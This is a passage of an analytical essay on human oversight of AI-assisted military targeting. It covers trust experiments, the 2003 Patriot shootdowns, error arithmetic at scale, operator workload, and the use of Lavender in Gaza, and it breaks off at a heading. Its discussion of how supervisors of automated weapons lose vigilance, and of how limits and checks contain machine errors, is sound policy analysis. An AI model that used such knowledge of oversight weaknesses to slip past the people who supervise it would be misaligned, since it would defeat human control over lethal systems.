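Israeli military personnel were more prone to distrust the machine than to trust it too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 participants, based on a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

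This result comes from a study that Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when intelligence officers had supplied the information than when software had. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

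The result matters because the participants were military personnel and the system resembled a real one. It weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But a lower approval rate doesn't show that they would catch more wrong targets. If a reviewer refuses right and wrong targets equally often, the share of approved targets that are wrong stays the same. Similarly, using the explanations to get soldiers to trust the software as much as they trust an analyst is an improvement only if the soldiers also become better at telling right targets from wrong ones.

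In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to shoot with a mouse click or hold fire. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that vision software puts on objects, and some of these labels were false. Neither true nor false labels significantly changed how often trainees made the right decision.

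Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, perhaps because the instructions warned them the labels could be wrong. In their fuller account of the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

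But the trainees' eyes were not always reliable, and in one set of clips they did far worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, the trainees who saw the sharper version of these clips decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle but only about 29 per cent for the camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors if the trainees had paid attention to it. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

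### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ partly because participants had different information. The Australians could see the stranger and largely ignored the labels, while the Israelis had to rely on information from someone else, so its source mattered to them. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, which probably protected them from being swayed by it. An officer who sees a yellow box marked "launcher" before looking at the vehicle has not yet formed their own answer.

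The stakes also differed, since nobody suffers if a survey participant misidentifies an aircraft, while the Israeli scenarios described harm to civilians. Higher stakes may make people prefer humans to machines. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, though drone operators disputed the finding.

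Time pressure might instead push people towards accepting advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from time pressure.

None of the experiments reproduces the conditions of real duty. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI was wrong half the time. A real officer may work with a system for months and find it nearly always right, while a superior waits for the next target. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching, which could help explain why the Israeli results look so different from press reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", in which people may rely on a machine because it lets them share the blame if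 the attack goes wrong.

Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force can also cause overreliance if its procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey of individual judgement would not detect this. The US Army had this problem with its Patriot crews in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on the screen showing the missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that Patriot identified missiles partly by their flight path, and that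 the Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

The crew signalled the object to identify itself and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and the navigator. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the two as Kevin Main and David Williams.

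A person therefore made the final decision, although Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured Patriot's automated settings. The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning only that it was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew.

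If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, and the Tornado's crew would probably have survived. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats much more than they had prepared for false alarms.

Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. MIT Technology Review reports that a US jet fired on a Patriot radar in the third incident of the campaign. In early April, Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the Army shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.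 Their shared mistake suggests that they were relying on much the same data.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent hit the wrong target. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also does not show what share of the machine's errors the crews caught, because it leaves out any friendly aircraft they correctly declined to shoot.

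Investigators mostly blamed the conditions the crews worked under. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the broad criteria, the training and the missing communications.

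Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army, traces them to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training never covered it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who in a sense did what the Army had taught them.

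Afterwards, British commanders called for a transponder check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for all kinds of transponder failure. The US Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the faults, and Hawley's team wrote guidance on design and training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them with "unbriefed surprises". SpaceNews reports that the board still considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success".

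Teaching crews to distrust the machine would also have been risky. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### How a better machine can make a worse supervisor

The general who asked for Hawley's study complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators. Staying vigilant is difficult when a machine is usually right. Suppose an officer reviews 20 proposals an hour. If one in 20 is wrong, the officer encounters an error about once an hour. If an upgrade reduces this to one in 1,000, the officer encounters one about every 50 hours, or once in six eight-hour shifts. Between errors, an officer who stops checking has the same record as one who continues. The officer also gets few chances to learn what the machine's errors look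 like.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported experimental evidence that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

Improving the machine can therefore make the overall result worse. Suppose its wrong-target rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 20 per cent of errors instead of 60. The share of proposals that are wrong and get past the reviewer then rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent. To keep that share from rising, the reviewer would have to catch at least a third of the errors. A big enough improvement outweighs the loss, since a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 times will do better than the original machine and reviewer together, even if its reviewer catches nothing.

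That holds only while conditions stay the same. If the enemy introduces a decoy that pushes the machine's wrong-target rate back up to 5 per cent, the reviewer will still catch only 20 per cent of errors, down from 60 before the upgrade. The wrong-target rate after review will then be 4 per cent, twice the earlier rate.

Skill can fade even in an officer who stays attentive. A crew that lets software label every aircraft gets no practice in labelling them by hand, but has to take over when the software is unreliable, which is when the task is hardest. Patriot's crews went from operating the system to supervising it so gradually that the Army did not change their training. The crews were good at the drills and so believed they were ready for combat. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for this condition.

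Dobos and colleagues discuss a similar worry about "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing skill in moral judgement. Deciding whether an attack is justified may also take practice, and soldiers who usually follow a machine's suggestion would get less of it. The concern is reasonable but so far rests on argument, and testing it would mean following the same soldiers for months or years.

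### Training, planted errors and second sources

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the cadets' results are encouraging. To test whether it works, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of officers and compare how many errors each half catches. The content of the training probably matters a great deal. If the estimate from the West Point results is right, practice in identifying targets without help would do more good than lessons about AI. A short course on AI might even do harm, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice the most. But they compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

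A force can also plant false proposals in the stream without telling the reviewing officer which ones they are. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. If one proposal in 50 is planted, an officer who reviews 20 an hour will see about three plants per shift, however good the machine is. The force can also measure the catch rate directly. If officers catch 60 of 100 plants, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

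The finding that people check a machine more carefully when its accuracy varies gives some indirect support for planting errors, but there seems to be no published trial of this method in military targeting. The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, including those nobody has discovered yet. The software would also need a reliable lock to prevent an attack if an officer approved a planted error.

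A second reviewer helps more if the two reviewers make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose each misses 40 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 16 per cent, and a wrong-target rate of 5 per cent will fall to 0.8 per cent. If they look at the same blurred image, the second may catch only a quarter of the errors the first missed, and the rate will fall only to 1.5 per cent. Two reviewers who can each refuse a target will also reject more correct targets. If each rejects 10 per cent of them independently, together they will reject 19 per cent.

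The F/A-18 case shows that three groups of people may add little when they all rely on the same data. The Tornado's attackers lacked a different kind of information, and the British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise. After data from another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk.

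Talbert also proposes changes to the procedure. The person who finds a target should not approve the attack. The screen should hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and whoever approves a strike should have to explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert accepts that these steps require more time and staff and that soldiers under pressure may find ways around them.

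The proposals are untested in targeting, but they fit what researchers have found elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti conclude that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so the Israeli result calls for caution. An explanation that makes soldiers more willing to accept the software's targets could also make a wrong target more convincing. Designers should test each explanation on wrong targets as well as right ones.

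Minimum review times are easy to impose and check, but they help only if the reviewer can learn more in that time. An officer given ten minutes to review one blurred image may simply wait until the time is up. Minimum times also increase staffing needs, since a system that proposes 60 targets an hour would need ten reviewers to give each target ten minutes.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would have learned more by waiting, but the delay could have killed them if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile. When a crew has only one minute, it is safer for the force to make corrections before the alarm. In this case, the force could have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was likely to have, loaded the identification codes, and taken the Patriot batteries into account when routing returning aircraft.

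## How the risk changes when one system engages many targets

The Patriot crews of 2003 handled one alarm at a time, and after each shootdown the Army could stop and change its orders. A system that attacks hundreds of targets a day leaves much less time to do that. It may be no more likely to be wrong about any single target, but its errors add up, and because every copy runs the same software, many errors can happen at once.

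### How errors add up

Suppose a system picks a wrong target with probability p, and its errors are independent. In N engagements it will make Np errors on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Engagements | Expected errors at 1% | Chance of at least one | Expected errors at 0.1% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 10% |
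| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 10 | over 99.9% |

Making the system ten times more accurate lets a force use it ten times as much for the same number of errors. Avoiding errors altogether is much harder. For a 95 per cent chance of completing 1,000 engagements without an error, the wrong-target rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need around 60,000 error-free trials to demonstrate that rate.

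People who rarely deal with very small probabilities can easily misjudge them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) imagines policymakers who hear that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side and reasonably conclude that it is fairly safe. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries operated alongside coalition aircraft that flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the number of times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each time, Patriot would have shot down hundreds of friendly aircraft.

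Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. If it had two million encounters with friendly aircraft, that is one shootdown per million encounters, but friendly aircraft also made up 2 of the 11 targets it engaged. The first rate matters to a pilot flying past a battery, while an officer deciding how far to trust a decision to fire needs the second. A claim that a system is "99.99 per cent safe" therefore means very little until someone explains whether the figure applies to each object the system observes or to each attack.

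### What clean trials leave open

If a system engages no wrong targets in 300 trials, testers can conclude only that its wrong-target rate is probably below 1 per cent. This uncertainty hardly matters if a force plans ten engagements, because even a 1 per cent rate would give an average of 0.1 errors. Over 10,000 engagements, though, the same test results are consistent with anything from no errors to an average of 100.

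As the number of engagements rises, the effect of uncertainty about the error rate grows faster than the effect of chance. If officers knew that the rate was exactly 1 per cent, they could expect 10,000 engagements to produce about 100 errors, give or take 20. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over that many attacks, but a mistaken estimate of the rate affects every attack in the same direction.

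Scharre cites an example from the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report on the Challenger disaster. Estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight ranged from 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Both groups would have expected the crew of any single flight to come home. If estimates of a weapon's chance of hitting a wrong target differed as widely, the higher one would imply about 100 wrong targets over 10,000 engagements, and the lower one probably none. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, within 100 missions of Challenger, so the engineers' estimate was probably closer.

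A force can settle the question by using the system, but it will hit fewer wrong targets while finding out if it goes slowly. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the first 300 attacks will hit about three wrong targets. At the Hornet's reported 110 attacks a day, those 300 take less than three days. If investigators then need a month to find out what the drones hit, the force will have launched another 3,300 attacks and hit about 33 more wrong targets.

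### When errors come together

Copies of one program do not fail independently. Scharre describes how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Every aircraft had the same software fault, which testing had not revealed.

The correlation r measures how strongly errors go together. It is 0 if an error in one engagement makes an error in another no more likely, and 1 if all engagements are right or wrong together. Each engagement adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of errors. If every pair has the same correlation, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further rp(1 − p), so the variance is

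Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from its average, is the square root of this. The table assumes 1,000 engagements a day and a wrong-target rate of 1 per cent, so the average is 10 errors a day in every row.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation | One way this could look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | Usually between 4 and 16 errors |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | About 20 errors on half of the days, none on the others |
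| 0.1 | 31.6 | About 110 errors on one day in eleven, none on the others |
| 1 | 99.5 | All 1,000 wrong on one day in a hundred, none on the others |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the standard deviation by ten. Such a correlation could arise if the enemy put out a decoy on a few days and it fooled the drones 11 per cent of the time on those days. If the force tested its drones on ten days chosen at random, it would have a 39 per cent chance of never encountering the decoy. Errors with a shared cause can therefore stay hidden through thousands of ordinary trials that would reveal independent errors.

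In the extreme case, a single fault makes every engagement wrong. For example, an update could reverse the labels for friendly and enemy vehicles. The system might still average ten errors a day over the long run, but 1,000 attacks on friendly vehicles in one morning could destroy a brigade, which ten scattered errors would not. Officials who look only at the average would consider this system as safe as one whose errors are spread out.

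Scharre thinks people are less vulnerable to this because they are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. This seems right for lapses of attention or judgement, but soldiers also share maps, training and intelligence, and three groups of operators all misread the same Navy jet in 2003. If headquarters sends every crew the same wrong address, differences in temperament hardly matter. A fair comparison would need the correlation between errors for both human crews and the software, and nobody seems to have measured either in combat.

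A force can lower the correlation by using different software in different weapons. Ukraine does this more or less by accident, as its forces use more than 70 AI-based systems to strike targets. A bug in one doesn't affect the others, though a decoy may fool several if their makers trained them on similar images. The drawback is that testers have to examine more than 70 systems instead of one.

### How much happens before someone stops it

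Scharre's main concern is "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the surroundings, how fast the system attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice and intervene. If a fleet shares a fault, its damage potential is the total for all the copies.

Scharre compares three weapons that could all use the same radar-hunting sensor. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours but has only one warhead. A hypothetical drone with several missiles might search for 8 to 24 hours. If the sensor started to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM or a Harpy could hit at most one wrong target, but the drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, unless a person had to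 approve each shot.

Suppose the drone carries eight missiles and fires one every ten minutes. If operators notice the fault and stop it after half an hour, it will have attacked three wrong targets. Without a radio link, they can't stop it, and it will attack eight. If fifty drones have the same fault, the totals are 150 and 400. A supervisor who fails to prevent the first error can therefore still prevent many later ones, provided they find out about it.

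The Patriot shootdowns support this, although the correction was imperfect. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept the batteries on standby so that they would not fire automatically. In Scharre's account, a false missile track then led an operator to bring one battery to "ready" while it was still in automatic mode, and it launched the missile that hit the Navy jet. Even so, people stopped the system after each shootdown. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so a system nobody could switch off might well have destroyed many more.

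### When opposing systems react to each other

Two systems can also cause a disaster together even if neither is faulty. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators first blamed an automated sale that ran unusually fast and set off high-speed trading programs. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market, and researchers still dispute how much each cause contributed. Scharre takes the crash as a warning about competing systems that interact faster than people can react and whose owners keep their methods secret from each other.

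In war, each side's system might respond to the other's attacks. If each response is on average 1.2 times as large as the attack that provoked it, the attacks become about six times as large after ten rounds. If it is 0.8 times as large, they shrink to about a tenth of their original size. Ten rounds at thirty seconds each take five minutes. If officers spent ten minutes on each decision, the same exchange would take more than an hour and a half, which might be long enough for somebody to telephone the other side. Every target could be legitimate, so a low wrong-target rate would not prevent this kind of escalation.

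There seems to be no documented case of autonomous weapons escalating a conflict in this way, and share trading is an imperfect comparison, since drones take minutes or hours to reach a target. But exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, as they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, while Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war. The danger is probably greatest before a war begins, because an autonomous drone that patrols a tense border and is allowed to shoot in self-defence could start the fighting.

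### How many targets one person can review

An officer working for eight hours can review 96 targets for five minutes each, or 1,440 for 20 seconds each. Reviewing all 1,440 for five minutes each in the same eight hours would take 15 officers working without pause. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping each officer within that limit would take 22 officers.

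A US Army targeting officer estimated to Bloomberg in 2024 that one person could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, an American software system, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the time for each target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the saving may come from clerical work that the software has taken over, so the officer may still spend just as long thinking about each target. But if 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the officer catches 60 per cent of those at either pace, wrong approvals rise from 0.6 to 1.6 an hour. If haste reduces the catch rate to 40 per cent, they rise to 2.4.

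Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed can distort oversight even when software is only advisory. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the process. That requirement would also limit the number of targets a force can approve to what its reviewers have time to examine.

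Researchers have studied a related question, which is how many drones or robots one person can handle. They call this number "fan-out". As *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) summarises the research, it depends on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long it takes to attend to it. The basic formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention, one operator can in theory manage ten drones. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to this interaction time, because a drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the average wait is two minutes, the number one operator can manage falls from ten to four.

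In one experiment, operators supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy air defences on a schedule. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones acted unless the operator objected, capacity was 36 per cent lower than predicted by the simple formula, which leaves out waiting time. A veto saves the time needed to approve each action, but the operator still has to notice which action to stop.

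The number of missiles or drones one person can manage varies with the task. In an experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each had to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight towards urgent targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that experienced operators could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions and cameras of only three. The supervision study had only five participants, who watched for technical faults and did not judge targets. Better displays cut the time to check one drone from five minutes to two. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on finding targets, in which requiring the operator's approval worked better than giving the operator a veto.

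In November 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 real and simulated robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The trial was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and sent drones and ground vehicles to search buildings and deal with mock enemies. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate and speech, and classified only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. The longest spell of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds.

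Earlier work had put the limit at 8 to 12 robots per operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that an operator can manage more by giving one command to many robots at once, which helps explain the jump to a hundred machines. The DARPA commander could order a search of a building and let the software choose which drones to send. In the same way, an officer could approve attacks on fifty vehicles with one command, without having looked at each one.

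The trial also made identification easy, because printed codes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots looked up each code in a table. Only two commanders took part, and both had worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues had to use a model's average for visual workload, which is probably the part of workload that matters most in checking targets. During the longest overload, the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

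Keeping an operator busy for less than 70 per cent of the time does not ensure that they can judge every target before a weapon strikes. Suppose twenty drones together select 40 targets an hour at random moments. The operator needs 20 seconds to judge each target, and the drone strikes 20 seconds after selecting it. The work takes up 22 per cent of the operator's time, but nearly one selection in five will come while the operator is still judging another. If the drones attack together to overwhelm the enemy's defences, the share will be much higher.

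### When targets become cheap

When analysts take a day to find each target, commanders reserve strikes for the most important ones. Once software proposes hundreds a day, commanders may start to attack targets that nobody would previously have spent time looking for. Lavender, for example, reportedly marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, observing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made it worthwhile to use steam for more things.

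The total number of wrong strikes falls only if the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. If human analysts misidentify 6 per cent of 1,000 targets, and software misidentifies 3 per cent of 5,000, wrong strikes rise from 60 to 150.

Even this may be too optimistic, because a force usually attacks the clearest targets first. In the first section's example of tank-detection software, the software selects 52 objects at the strictest threshold, of which 2 are not tanks. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 in the same software raises the number of selections to 185, of which 90 are not tanks. About two thirds of the additional targets are not tanks.

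A longer target list doesn't always lead to more strikes. If bombs are scarcer than targets, commanders can use the list to choose better targets instead. When there are more strikes, the effect on civilians depends partly on what those strikes replace. If a hundred drone attacks replace an artillery barrage on a town, they may kill fewer civilians, even if several drones hit the wrong vehicle. But if the attacks are added to the barrage, the drones' greater accuracy doesn't offset the additional deaths.

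### Many weapons and few people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they made no errors. Because they need no supervision, anyone who can afford them can use them in any number. If small drones that hunt people become cheap, a small group could kill as many people as an army could and leave the buildings intact. Russell therefore regards such drones as potential weapons of mass destruction.

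The argument that autonomy enables mass attacks is convincing. If a strike with one piloted drone takes three to six people, 10,000 simultaneous strikes would need 30,000 to 60,000, and at least one of them would probably refuse or warn the victims. A few hundred people might be able to launch 10,000 autonomous drones. Better accuracy increases the danger when the person giving the order wants to kill civilians, because it makes the weapon more efficient at killing them.

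The argument is weaker on the supply of weapons. Somebody has to build, arm, transport and launch 10,000 drones, and Ukraine needed wartime supply lines to use that many Hornets in three months. Victims could also shoot drones down or put up nets, though jamming wouldn't stop a drone that has no radio link. These obstacles would probably stop a small terrorist group for now, but not a government that wanted to attack its own people and didn't trust its soldiers to do so. Russell's argument is much stronger against cheap weapons that target people than against a missile-defence gun on a ship, because nobody could use that gun to massacre a city.

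### The case for scale

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, thinks most proposals to restrict autonomous weapons are well intentioned but badly informed. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that they are likely to weaken national security and put more lives at risk. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the widespread view that such weapons are unacceptable because they aren't human. On this side of the argument, using one system widely can be an advantage.

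Autonomous targeting could make precise weapons more common. Scharre accepts that guided munitions have dramatically reduced civilian casualties, and a force that can put good target recognition in every cheap drone no longer has to reserve accuracy for its most expensive weapons. Autonomous targeting could also make every unit follow the same rules. For example, C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, automatically draws a zone around each friendly aircraft into which it will not fire. A person still confirms each target, but the zone applies even if the crew is tired or angry.

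The biggest advantage of using one system across many weapons may be that faults are faster to find and fix. If a fleet carries out 1,000 engagements a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 will show up after about ten days. With a single weapon that fires once a day, it would take 27 years. Shared software causes correlated errors, but it also lets engineers repair every copy overnight, whereas the Army would need months to retrain hundreds of crews.

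This works only if somebody finds out what the weapons hit, and forces often don't. The same channel can deliver a bad update, or an enemy's malicious code, to every weapon at once. A sensible force would install each update on a few weapons first and watch them, though this would make updating slower. Scharre notes that organisations can make dangerous technology much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents and other non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and had not lost a submarine certified under it when Scharre wrote. But he doubts that every armed force with autonomous weapons would be as disciplined as one small part of one navy.

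### Limiting number, area and time

A force can limit the damage without knowing the error rate if it restricts how much a system may do before people check the results. If it divides 1,000 engagements into blocks of 50 and starts each block only after investigators have examined the previous one, a fault that makes every attack wrong causes 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. If the fault makes 5 per cent of attacks wrong, investigators have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in the first block. At 1 per cent, the chance is only 40 per cent. Blocks protect well against severe shared faults, but mild ones can go undetected for some time.

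The limit on the number of attacks has to apply to the combined total for all weapons with the same software. If the limit were five targets per drone, 200 drones could still make 1,000 attacks on the same morning. Dividing the attacks into small blocks also does little good if the next block starts before anyone knows what the last one hit.

Limits on area and time work differently, by reducing what the weapon can encounter. Planners can check a few square kilometres of sea for neutral ships, and the check remains useful for half an hour but not for three days. An area limit depends on accurate navigation, so an enemy that feeds the weapon false satellite-navigation signals could lead it out of the permitted area. A timer that disarms the weapon is harder to interfere with. The force also has to decide what the weapon does if its radio link fails. In Scharre's terms, a "fail-safe" weapon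 then attacks only targets that people have already authorised, while a "fail-deadly" one continues to look for new targets.

A limit on speed would give supervisors time to react. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to abort an obviously mistaken shot, but it is hardly enough to review a target, and a single officer who spent five seconds on each target could still let through 720 an hour. Civil aviation is much stricter. *GURU* (2026) notes that under American rules for small drones, one person may not fly more than one at a time without a waiver, even if the drones carry only cameras.

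All these limits have military drawbacks. If a ship's defences had to pause after 20 shots, the enemy could send 20 decoys followed by a real missile. Strict limits on number therefore suit attacks better than last-second defence, where the crew can at least reach the machine and switch it off. Blocks and pauses also don't reduce the total number of strikes over a long war unless the force caps that total too. And a commander can lift a limit that exists only in orders, as happened with Patriot's automatic mode. Such orders are useless against the deliberate mass killing that Russell fears. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict who can build or buy the weapons in large numbers.

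## What happened in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, software helped armed forces produce targets much faster than staff could by hand, and people formally approved the strikes. Israel's Lavender and America's Maven are decision-support systems, so they cannot attack anything by themselves. Human approval still failed to protect many civilians, for reasons that differ between the two wars.

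### How Lavender came to be trusted

Most public knowledge of how Israel used Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Their accounts appeared in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers describe software that used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The score estimated how likely a person was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

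Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of militant groups, then searched for those characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes this kind of system without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which people who have fled their homes also do.

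In earlier wars, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after checking each one at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, of any rank, as a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and its analysts could not check tens of thousands of people by hand. Before that decision, the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool.

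Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90 per cent of the selections were correct, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. Checking a random sample before wide adoption was sensible, but it is unclear whether anyone had decided beforehand what result would be good enough.

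### What "90 per cent accurate" measured

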